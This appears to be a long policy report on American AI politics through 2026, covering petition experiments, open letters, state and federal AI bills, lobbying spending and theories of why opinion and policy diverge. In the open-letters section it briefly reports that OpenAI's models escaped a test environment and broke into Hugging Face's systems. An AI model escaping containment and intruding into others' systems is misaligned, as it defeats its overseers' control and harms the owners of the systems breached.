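| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |

In their abstract, Battiston and colleagues write that politicizing AI "reduces engagement in political mobilization". Their introduction is more accurate, because it attributes the drop of about 3 points in willingness to sign to the non-pessimistic statements. The pessimistic statement had no detectable effect, though its true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 3.

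The distinction matters for politicians because a candidate who campaigns on AI and jobs is likely to warn about job losses. In the experiment, the pessimistic statement made more people want intervention but did not clearly make more of them willing to sign a petition. Based on this result, a candidate has no reason to fear that such warnings will reduce signatures, and little reason to expect that they will increase them.

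These effects are on what people said they would do. The researchers had hoped to match real signatures to questionnaires by their times, according to the experiment's registration, *Beliefs and attitudes on automation and AI* (Battiston et al., 2024). They could not trace signatures to the statements people had read, so nobody knows whether any of the statements changed the number of people who signed.

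Even the 3-point drop is somewhat uncertain. People who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue, while the control group did not have to. The researchers had planned four groups of 2,900 but ended up with 3,304 people in the control group and between 2,650 and 2,773 in each of the others, probably because many people gave up at the questions. Those who left tended to be younger, poorer and less educated. Adjusting for such differences did not weaken the results, but the researchers could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as patience.

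The effects roughly doubled when the researchers included only people who had made fewer than three mistakes on these questions. The researchers suggest that the main results may therefore understate the influence of political messages. But the control group wasn't asked these questions, so this analysis appears to compare careful readers with a mixture of careful and careless people, and careful people might be less willing to sign petitions whatever they read.

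Comparing the three statements avoids this problem because all their readers faced the same kind of questions. People who read the pessimistic statement were about 4 points more willing to sign than people who read either of the others. This suggests that a message's content matters more than whether a politician talks about AI at all.

The drop in willingness was largest in the United States, at 5.1 points for both the optimistic and the balanced statements. It was smaller and not statistically significant in Germany and Italy, though the differences between countries could be due to chance.

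Among people over 65, the pessimistic statement did increase willingness to sign, by 6.7 points. Most people that age have retired, so they were probably worried about other people's jobs or the country's economy. The researchers looked at a dozen groups, so one or two striking results could appear by chance. But the share of older people choosing the pessimistic petition rose by 7.7 points, which would be unusually large for a chance result.

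The experiment is also weak evidence of how people who rarely think about AI would respond if politicians raised it, because everyone in the control group had just answered pages of questions on the subject. The comparison measures the effect of one more political statement on people who are already thinking about AI and jobs.

When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the same people again around the turn of the year, the statements no longer had a detectable effect on policy preferences. Half of these respondents said they had become more politically active on AI and automation or would soon, mostly by talking to family, friends and colleagues. Given how many had failed to sign a petition, the promises deserve some skepticism.

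### Other studies of real signing

The low signing rate may be largely due to when people received the link. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, who chatted with an AI model for about seven minutes. Some models tried to persuade people to sign a real petition on a cause such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty or animal welfare, while others discussed a neutral topic. Immediately afterwards, participants could sign on a separate website with their name and email address, and the researchers counted only those who completed the process.

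The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. So at least 12.8% of the first experiment's persuasion group must have signed, over four times the rate in the experiment on AI and jobs. The causes, countries and methods all differed, so timing can't explain the whole gap. But we can't assume that only 1 in 15 people who promise any kind of political action will follow through.

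Hackenburg and colleagues also found no sign that the approaches that changed opinions most were the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 versions of the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, although with so few versions, the true correlation could still be moderately positive or negative. Similarly, in the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign.

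Conversations mainly changed the opinions of people who had not supported a petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. If the same is true of AI, a campaign for regulation might get more signatures by asking people who already want it than by trying to persuade the rest. A campaign that tests its messages only by measuring agreement could then choose one that gets fewer signatures.

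There is less evidence on catastrophic risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion at Harvard, and that 96% then agreed the risk should be a global priority. These are the opinions of people who had chosen to attend, and the main results do not include signing or donating. No published experiment appears to have recorded whether people sign a petition or give money after reading about catastrophic risk from AI.

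### Open letters on advanced AI

Signature counts from real campaigns don't show how many people saw a letter and ignored it, and those who signed may not agree with the text. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter received over 50,000 signatures in less than two months.

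For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 of the early signers and received contributions from 37. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the most apocalyptic fears in the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, "disagreed with almost every line". The contributors signed mostly because they thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention. The institute had approached these experts personally, so the thousands who signed later may have agreed with more of the letter.

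AI companies did not pause. One signer, Peter Reiner, believed the letter had given them an excuse to be more cautious, but admitted it was impossible to know whether they had slowed down.

The Future of Life Institute's next major letter, the *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The signers included Prince Harry, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama, also signed, as Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* reported. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signers the broadest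 group ever to support an open letter on AI safety.

The statement had more than 800 signatures at its launch and more than 15,000 later that day. One copy of its page shows 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Future of Life Institute's list of letters shows 134,015. That figure is probably more recent, because the list also includes a declaration from March 2026. The institute verifies email addresses and filters out duplicates.

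The statement's 134,015 signatures are about 2% of the 6.8 million that Battiston and colleagues projected from Americans alone, although it had worldwide news coverage and people could sign it from any country. If every signer were American, that would be an average of about 308 per congressional district. A member of Congress can't tell from the total how many signers are constituents, so the statement is easier to ignore than the same number of letters from local people.

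Congress has not adopted the ban. According to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter from employees of the leading AI companies, those companies believed by July 2026 that they could be close to automating AI research. The signers warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" this work.

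The letter had 1,134 signatures on July 28, the day of its release, and 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The first day's list, preserved in akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta.

Many employees who signed the letter had some protection, even though it could lead to limits on their own employer and so might seem riskier to sign than an ordinary petition. Senior executives signed too, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, or 24%, chose to remain anonymous. If anonymity was more common at companies that had not endorsed the letter, that would suggest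 some employees feared the consequences of signing.

These signers also wanted different things. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said many of them did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, wrote beside his signature that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Both positions are consistent with the letter, which calls for the means to slow down but doesn't specify when to use them.

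The letter's influence is hard to separate from that of the events around it. A week before it was published, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) connected his change of tone to the break-in. The Trump administration had also been restricting the release of advanced models for two months before the letter, so later restrictions could be part of that policy rather than a response to the signers.

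## What lawmakers did with AI bills, 2024 to 2026

By December 2026, Congress had not passed rules for the most advanced AI models, although about eight in ten voters in closely fought states and districts said they wanted guardrails. Several of the largest AI companies wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI, but it had refused twice. California and New York had adopted safety laws, both weaker than the bills their legislatures first approved.

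### How to score agreement between opinion and policy

*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) compared public opinion with the law on 39 policies in all 50 states. National polls rarely include enough people from Wyoming to measure opinion there, so Lax and Phillips estimated how support for each policy varied with people's demographic traits and where they lived. They used those estimates to predict support among each type of person in a state, then weighted the predictions by how many such people the census counted there.

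They called a policy *congruent* if the state had it and most people wanted it, or if the state lacked it and most people didn't want it:

Congruence = state–policy pairs in which the law agrees with the majority ÷ all pairs

Across 1,950 state-policy pairs (39 policies in 50 states), the law agreed with the majority only about half the time, no better than chance. Agreement was more common on issues that got a lot of public attention.

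Lax and Phillips also found that states where more people wanted a policy were much more likely to have it. Both findings can be true. If states adopted a policy only once 75% of people wanted it, opinion would clearly matter, but every state with support between 50% and 75% would lack a policy that most of its people wanted.

### California's two safety bills

California's SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. The legislature passed the bill by a wide margin, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

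Support for the bill varied widely depending on who paid for the poll. A survey for the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, found 77% support. It asked whether companies should have to test AI models for safety risks before releasing them, which is hard to oppose. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in support and 46% against. In its question, the Chamber warned of a new state agency, heavy fines for small startups and companies leaving California.

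Both polls are weak evidence of what Californians thought of SB 1047, because few of them knew what was in the bill and each question presented only one side. The polls suggest that most people liked the idea of safety testing and that a hostile campaign could have reduced their support. A fairer poll would have included both sides' best arguments, in random order.

Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, exactly one year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. But it doesn't require outside audits, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while other technology companies and trade groups argued for leaving the subject to Congress.

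No independent poll on SB 53 seems to have been published. The 77% got much of what they asked for if they wanted companies to do the testing and tell the public about it, but not if they wanted someone outside the company to check the results.

Two weeks later, Newsom made a similar choice on chatbots and children. He signed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and remind children that they are talking to a machine. He vetoed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them. In the national survey by Toscano and Stone, 63% of registered voters opposed children having AI friends or companions, including 23% who would allow it in exceptional cases. Those voters weren't asked about AB 1064 itself, but the veto went against the majority's general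 view.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original bill barred developers from releasing an advanced model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it.

New York's rewritten law resembles SB 53. It drops the ban on releasing dangerous models and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and creates an office to oversee developers.

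Supporters often cited a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers favored the version of the bill that the legislature passed in June. New Yorkers who supported that version because it would keep dangerous models off the market might think the final law failed to do what they wanted, while those who mainly wanted companies to disclose their safety plans might be satisfied.

### Attempts to stop state AI laws

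In May 2025, the House passed a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban on July 1 by 99 votes to 1.

Senators were less opposed to the ban than that vote suggests. Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass it in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. The House had passed the full bill by a single vote, although some members said later that they hadn't known about the ban. Republican leaders tried again within months.

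This time it tried to attach the ban to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Republican leaders dropped the attempt in early December 2025. On December 11, Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws. He used it to threaten states with lawsuits and lost funds, and to ask officials to draft a national law that would override state rules but leave child-safety laws in place.

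The best poll on the question is probably Toscano and Stone's, in which 62% said states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home. But its sponsor opposed preemption, and its wording left out the companies' main argument, that 50 sets of rules would be hard to follow. Someone could want states to be free to regulate and also like the idea of a single national standard. In a May 2025 survey cited in *As the US Midterms Approach*, more than 70% of likely voters similarly wanted both state and federal regulators involved in AI policy.

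### Congress in 2026

In 2025, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The bill had almost no opponents in either chamber, but lawmakers found it much harder to agree on rules for AI developers.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan had jointly written a draft bill. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft within a week, and it described Democrats as split between compromise and sweeping regulation.

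Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, with Trahan among its first sponsors. It would require developers of the most advanced models to assess catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and undergo independent audits, with stricter rules for larger companies (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). It would also set national standards to avoid rules that differ from state to state.

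That combination is hard to compare with public opinion. In February 2026, the AI Policy Institute surveyed 3,969 likely voters in eight states with competitive Senate races, and 81% preferred guardrails on AI while 6% preferred no regulation. Passing the FRONTIER Act would be consistent with that majority's preference. But if its national standards replaced stricter state laws, it would go against the 62% who want states to be free to regulate. "Guardrails" could also describe almost any bill, from a requirement to publish a safety plan to a ban on training larger models.

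In September, senators considered a duty of care under which the commerce secretary could ask AI developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Two weeks later, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar said their talks on an AI safety bill had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that a committee could not vote on the bill until after the election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

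The House was no faster. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17. That count evidently leaves out a bill on data centers and electricity, which the House passed 417 to 3 on September 16.

#### A bill that asks states to think about it

The electricity bill would require state regulators to consider charging data centers the full cost of the power lines and other upgrades they need, but states could reject the idea. *House Passes Bill Taking Aim at Data Center Electricity Costs* (Gold, 2026) explains that Congress can't force state regulators to follow federal standards when they set electricity rates.

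The bill would write into law parts of a voluntary pledge that the White House had promoted and more than 300 utilities, technology companies and others had signed. Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026) noted that both lead sponsors and many of the Republican co-sponsors were in competitive races. Allison Clements, a former federal energy regulator, thought the bill was useful as a show of support for what states and towns were already doing, but expected it to change little directly.

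Senate Democrats blocked the House-passed data center bill because they thought it didn't go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* (2026). A second attempt failed on September 30, in the Senate's last votes before the midterms (Associated Press' *Data center bill falls short in Senate* (2026)). Martin Heinrich, the top Democrat on the Senate energy committee, had his own bill to make data centers pay for the grid infrastructure they need.

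In a poll cited by ABC News' *House passes bill aimed at addressing impact of data centers* (2026), nearly two-thirds of Americans were extremely or very concerned about data centers' effect on energy prices. But the poll measured concern about prices, so it can't show whether people preferred this bill to no bill or agreed with the Democrats who held out for a stronger one.

When reporters asked how they planned to address AI more broadly, some House Republicans pointed to the electricity bill, which, as Gold noted, contains nothing about AI safety. The same week, more than 100 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session until Congress advanced meaningful AI safeguards. Trump was still rejecting calls for regulation.

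### Data centers in states and towns

State governments could impose binding rules. In 2025, Oregon required its regulators to classify large data centers as a separate group of electricity customers, so that households would not pay for power lines built for the data centers. Texas passed a law that lets its grid operator cut off power to the biggest new users in an emergency. In 2026, Hochul approved New York's one-year moratorium on new projects. Opponents of development won 46 of that year's first 49 local votes.

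These measures fit public opinion better than anything Congress did on the subject. Navigator's respondents had preferred charging companies their fair share, which is roughly Oregon's approach, to stopping construction. By late August 2026, a University of Massachusetts Amherst survey cited by Roll Call found that 65% would oppose an AI data center in their own community. New York's moratorium goes further than opposing a local data center, because someone can object to one nearby and still want one built upstate.

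### After the midterms

Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027. They could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, according to a letter from Hickenlooper's Senate office (2026). Even with 56, they would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes most bills require. Overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and two-thirds of the House. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the veto threat to push Congress toward lighter rules.

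AI also became an issue in the contest to lead Senate Democrats. In a November 19 letter, Senator John Hickenlooper asked both candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, for a plan to regulate AI from the first day. He suggested outside evaluations of AI systems, a special Senate committee on AI, and a possible ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable versions of themselves. Very few officials had proposed measures aimed so directly at preventing loss of control of advanced AI.

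Van Hollen replied four days later. He promised to move bipartisan bills requiring independent evaluations of leading AI companies and making developers liable for the risks they create, according to Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. He also proposed a joint committee of the House and Senate. Liability is popular in polls about children, but his plan covers a much wider range of harms.

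The new Democratic majority can investigate AI companies without Trump's signature, by demanding documents and testimony. In *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, Hendrix and Jackson (2026) are keeping a list of inquiries that lawmakers have promised. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, has announced one into the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts tougher oversight and possibly a federal standard, but also predicts that state laws will still differ.

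### The score

The table applies a rough version of Lax and Phillips's test to ten decisions. The "industry" column gives the position of most large AI companies, or of data-center developers in the case of New York's moratorium.

| Measure | Nearest poll | Outcome | Matched the majority? | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, California | 77% for safety testing; 28% for the bill in the Chamber's poll | Vetoed, September 2024 | No | Won |
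| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | 62% want states free to regulate | Removed by the Senate, July 2025 | Yes | Lost |
| SB 53, California | 77% for safety testing | Signed, September 2025 | Partly | Mixed |
| AB 1064, California | 63% oppose AI companions for children | Vetoed, October 2025 | No | Won |
| Ban on state AI laws in the defense bill | 62% want states free to regulate | Dropped, December 2025 | Yes | Lost |
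| Executive order against state AI laws | 62% want states free to regulate | Signed, December 2025 | No | Won |
| RAISE Act, New York | 84% for the original bill | Signed in weaker form, December 2025 | Partly | Mixed |
| Data-center moratorium, New York | 65% of Americans oppose one in their community | Approved, 2026 | Probably | Lost |
| Federal data-center electricity bill | Nearly two-thirds very worried about energy prices | Passed the House, blocked in the Senate, September 2026 | No | Mixed |
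| Federal safety rules for advanced AI | 81% want guardrails | None passed by December 2026 | No | Mixed |

Policy matched majority opinion in three of the ten cases, or five counting partial matches. The industry won three and lost three. The stalemate over federal safety rules counts as "mixed" because companies avoided new obligations but didn't get the national standard that many of them wanted.

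The score depends heavily on how one counts. Lax and Phillips scored the laws in force rather than each attempt to change them. By that standard, California's two safety bills count as one partial match, its two chatbot bills count as another, and the three fights over state AI laws count as one full match, since Congress has not banned those laws. That leaves seven cases, of which two match fully and five match at least partly. The range widens from 30–50% to 29–71%, mostly because compromises are hard to classify.

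The score also depends on which cases are included. Adding Oregon's electricity law and the Take It Down Act would raise it, but there are probably many more popular proposals that died in state committees, and adding those would lower it. Lax and Phillips avoided this problem by checking the same list of policies in every state, whether or not anyone had introduced a bill. Researchers could do the same for AI with perhaps 20 policies, such as independent audits and age limits for chatbots. They would need neutral polls large enough to estimate support in each state.

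Such a list should include policies on jobs, but none of these ten measures is mainly about jobs. In Toscano and Stone's survey, 76% of voters wanted a federal law requiring employers to report layoffs caused by AI.

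## Explanations for the gap between opinion and policy on AI

Majorities got at least part of what they wanted in five of the ten AI decisions scored above, and the industry won three outright. Any explanation for the gap between opinion and policy therefore has to account for the companies' defeats as well as the public's. Political scientists developed the main explanations before AI became a political issue, when they were studying why popular policies often fail.

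### Why a large group can lose to a small one

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to pursue interests their members share. If a campaign wins a rule that helps everyone, people who didn't help pay for it benefit as much as those who did. Each person does best by letting others pay, so the campaign may never start. Economists call this the *free-rider problem*. The problem is less severe in a small group with large stakes, because one member may gain enough to pay for the campaign alone.

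Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI rule is worth $20 a year to each of 100 million people and costs each of four firms $500 million a year. Both sides have $2 billion a year at stake. Suppose also that every $1 million spent on lobbying moves the rule's chance of passing by one percentage point. Counting only the first year, the expected returns are:

One firm spends $1 million: 0.01 × $500 million = $5 million

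One person gives $20: 0.0000002 × $20 = $0.000004

The firm gets back five times what it spent, and the person gets back almost nothing. If all 100 million people gave ten cents, they would raise $10 million and improve the rule's chances by ten percentage points, which is worth $2 to each of them. But anyone who kept the ten cents would still get almost all of the $2.

Olson's argument explains why a paralegal worried about her job doesn't hire a lobbyist. It also fits the success of data-center opponents. A family beside a proposed site has far more than $20 at stake, and a few hundred neighbors can organize more easily than 100 million strangers.

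Catastrophic risk should be the hardest cause to organize around, since everyone would benefit from preventing a disaster whether or not they helped. Yet groups concerned about it have plenty of money, because a few rich donors care about more than their own share of the benefit. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy with close ties to AI executives, has funded such groups for years. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency fund manager, told Curi he began giving after seeing how much Leading the Future was raising, because he feared it would frighten politicians into silence. Industry money can therefore prompt donations to the other side, an effect Olson's simple model leaves out.

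### Who pays and who benefits

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson asked whether a policy's costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. The four combinations produce different kinds of politics, shown here with examples from AI.

| | A few people benefit | Many people benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few people pay | *Interest-group politics*: artists against AI developers over copyright | *Entrepreneurial politics*: safety rules for the largest AI developers |
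| Many people pay | *Client politics*: tax breaks for a data center | *Majoritarian politics*: AI lessons in public schools |

Both sides of the copyright debate had a lot at stake and organized, and the White House's AI Action Plan gave neither what it wanted. Safety rules are harder to pass because the developers who would bear the costs follow the bill closely, while most of the people who would benefit don't read it. Wilson thought such laws could still pass if a skilled advocate, whom he called a policy entrepreneur, used a scandal or crisis to rouse the public. Ralph Nader did this for car safety in the 1960s.

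Several people in AI policy fit that description. Scott Wiener wrote both of California's safety bills as a state senator and won a seat in Congress in November. Abdul El-Sayed called for a ban on superintelligent AI in October, before winning Michigan's Senate race. There have also been crises, such as when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. Two months later, senators discussed a duty of care for AI developers. Wilson's theory helps explain why AI safety bills got as far as they did, but not why governors vetoed one and weakened another.

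### Lobbyists and money on both sides

Companies have hired far more lobbyists than their critics have. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) used federal filings to count 3,570 people who lobbied on AI, data centers or self-driving vehicles in 2025. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. Over the same period, the number of organizations paying for this lobbying rose from just over 300 to more than 1,000. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55).

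A lobbyist with five clients can do more than a lobbyist with one, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. They found 6,110 pairings in 2025. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82%, and unions, universities and advocacy groups for 18%.

Public Citizen's count of AI lobbyists overstates the effort to block AI rules. A lobbyist who mentioned AI in one filing counts the same as one who worked only on AI, and the clients include Netflix, Walmart and the American Hospital Association. Public Citizen, which campaigns for regulation, says the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal rules, but the number of lobbyists doesn't measure their effect on policy.

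The spending figures below come from Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026), Sludge (2026), Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

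| Period | What the figure covers | Amount | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | Lobbying firms' fees for AI work | Almost $130 million | Bloomberg Government |
| 2025 | 11 large technology companies | Over $105 million | Sludge |
| January–March 2026 | 11 technology and AI companies and their trade groups | $20 million | Issue One |
| January–June 2026 | Google | About $6.5 million | Digi.no |
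| January–June 2026 | Anthropic | $3.53 million | Digi.no |
| January–June 2026 | OpenAI | $2.22 million | Digi.no |
| July–September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia | About $7.5 million, up 61% in a year | POGO |
| July–September 2026 | Meta | $5.9 million | Gold |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. The companies' totals also include lobbying on taxes, trade and other issues. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, puts fees higher, at more than $53 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 36% in a year. That implies about $39 million for the first quarter of 2025, more than the $37.2 million that Bloomberg Government called a record for the fourth quarter. The two analyses must have counted different work, so comparing them can't show how fast fees grew.

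The industry's political money does not all support the same side. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) counts over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms. That total includes Anthropic's gifts to a group that favors stricter rules. Those gifts had reached $40 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). In Illinois, OpenAI supported a bill to shield developers from liability for some disasters that kill or seriously injure 100 or more people, while Anthropic supported a rival bill requiring developers to publish safety plans (Fortune, 2026).

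Available counts of election spending do not put the AI industry far ahead of its opponents. Curi reports that safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races by mid-October. Gage, using a tracker of election filings, found that super PACs opposed to the industry's agenda had spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million by those supporting it. Leading the Future's later total of $37.6 million makes the contest closer. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that wants AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but these figures show that this is wrong about elections. The industry's clearest advantage is in lobbyists, who can influence details of legislation that candidates won't mention in their ads.

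### Quiet bills and public fights

Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually gets its way on subjects the public ignores. He studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters cared about these rules, so politicians had little reason to study them and tended to defer to managers, who knew the subject well. When voters started to care, politicians had to answer to them, and the managers' expertise and connections counted for less.

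If the same is true of AI, companies should win on obscure provisions and struggle once a fight becomes public. The table applies this to the attempts to stop state AI laws and two other decisions. Its ratings of public attention are rough judgments, not counts of news stories.

| Decision | Public attention | Result for large AI companies | Fits Culpepper? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California governor's decision on SB 1047, September 2024 | High for a state bill | Won | No |
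| House vote on the ten-year ban on state AI laws, May 2025 | Low | Won | Yes |
| Senate vote on the same ban, July 2025 | High | Lost | Yes |
| Ban on state AI laws in the defense bill, December 2025 | High | Lost | Yes |
| Limits on chip sales to China in the same defense bill | Probably lower | Won | Probably |
| Executive order against state AI laws, December 2025 | High | Won | No |
| Draft bill with a three-year freeze on state laws, June 2026 | High | No vote | Partly |

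The House and Senate votes on the ten-year ban are the best evidence for Culpepper's argument. The House passed the ban before some of its members had noticed it, and the Senate removed it about six weeks later, after a public campaign. But state officials had also had time to object by then, so publicity wasn't the only difference between the two votes.

The defense bill offers a second comparison. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November that Republicans were again seeking support for the ban, which gave opponents time to respond. Leaders dropped the ban in early December. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* reports that lawmakers also dropped limits on chip sales to China, which helped the chipmaker Nvidia. The industry lost the prominent fight and won the more technical one,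 as Culpepper would expect. But lawmakers removed a proposal in both cases, so the general difficulty of changing the law explains both results equally well.

The two clear exceptions were each decided by one person. All three of the industry's outright wins in the earlier score came from a governor or president acting alone: Governor Newsom's vetoes of SB 1047 and the chatbot bill AB 1064, and Trump's order. Persuading one governor is easier for a lobbyist than persuading half a legislature, even when newspapers are covering the decision. But governors don't always side with companies, as New York's data-center moratorium shows.

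The theory can explain any result if analysts decide how much attention a bill received after they know who won. For example, someone could defend it by saying that SB 1047 was never really a public fight because few Californians knew what was in it. Researchers could avoid this problem by counting news stories about a provision before lawmakers voted on it. They would have plenty to study, since the American Action Forum, a nonprofit, lists at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, according to POGO. They would also find quiet industry wins that are missing from the table because nobody reported them.

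Local data-center fights fit Culpepper's argument better, because developers often did well in private dealings with officials but usually did badly once residents could vote. The super PACs' behavior also fits. Sledge describes the industry stepping "away from the limelight" after the Manhattan primary and spending little on races that might have drawn attention to it.

### Whether public opinion has any influence

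Gilens and Page concluded in *Testing Theories of American Politics* that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" on national policy. They took 1,779 survey questions about policy changes proposed from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They estimated how much each outcome depended on the opinions of people with average incomes, the opinions of people near the 90th percentile of income, and the positions of powerful interest groups.

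When the affluent and interest groups were neutral, a proposal had about a 30% chance of adoption whether few or many average citizens supported it. With the other two influences neutral in each case, the chance rose from 18% to 45% as support among the affluent went from one in five to four in five, and from 16% to 47% as interest groups went from strongly opposed to strongly in favor.

Average and affluent Americans usually want the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the Rich Win?* that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. Affluent Americans got their way on 53% of these and average Americans on 47%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Omar Bashir similarly argued in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) that Gilens and Page's statistical model tends to underestimate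 the influence of average citizens.

Branham and colleagues' count of wins probably overstates the middle class's influence. In 67 of its 87 wins, the middle class opposed a change and the change failed, as most proposals do anyway. The affluent had an advantage, but far from complete control. Changes that only the affluent wanted happened 37% of the time, compared with 26% for changes that only the middle class wanted.

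Enns argues in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that disagreement between income groups may not matter much. In his example, 72% of middle-income people want more money for schools and 52% want a higher minimum wage. Among the affluent, the figures are 60% and 40%. The groups differ by 12 points on both policies, but both support school funding more. A politician who listened only to the affluent would therefore still put schools first, as middle-income people want. Enns calls this "coincidental representation".

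Support for regulating AI is so broad that affluent Americans probably share it, in which case their influence can't explain why Congress hasn't acted. Interest groups could explain it, but Gilens and Page's measure subtracts opponents from supporters, and AI companies are on both sides of some bills, so their positions may partly cancel out.

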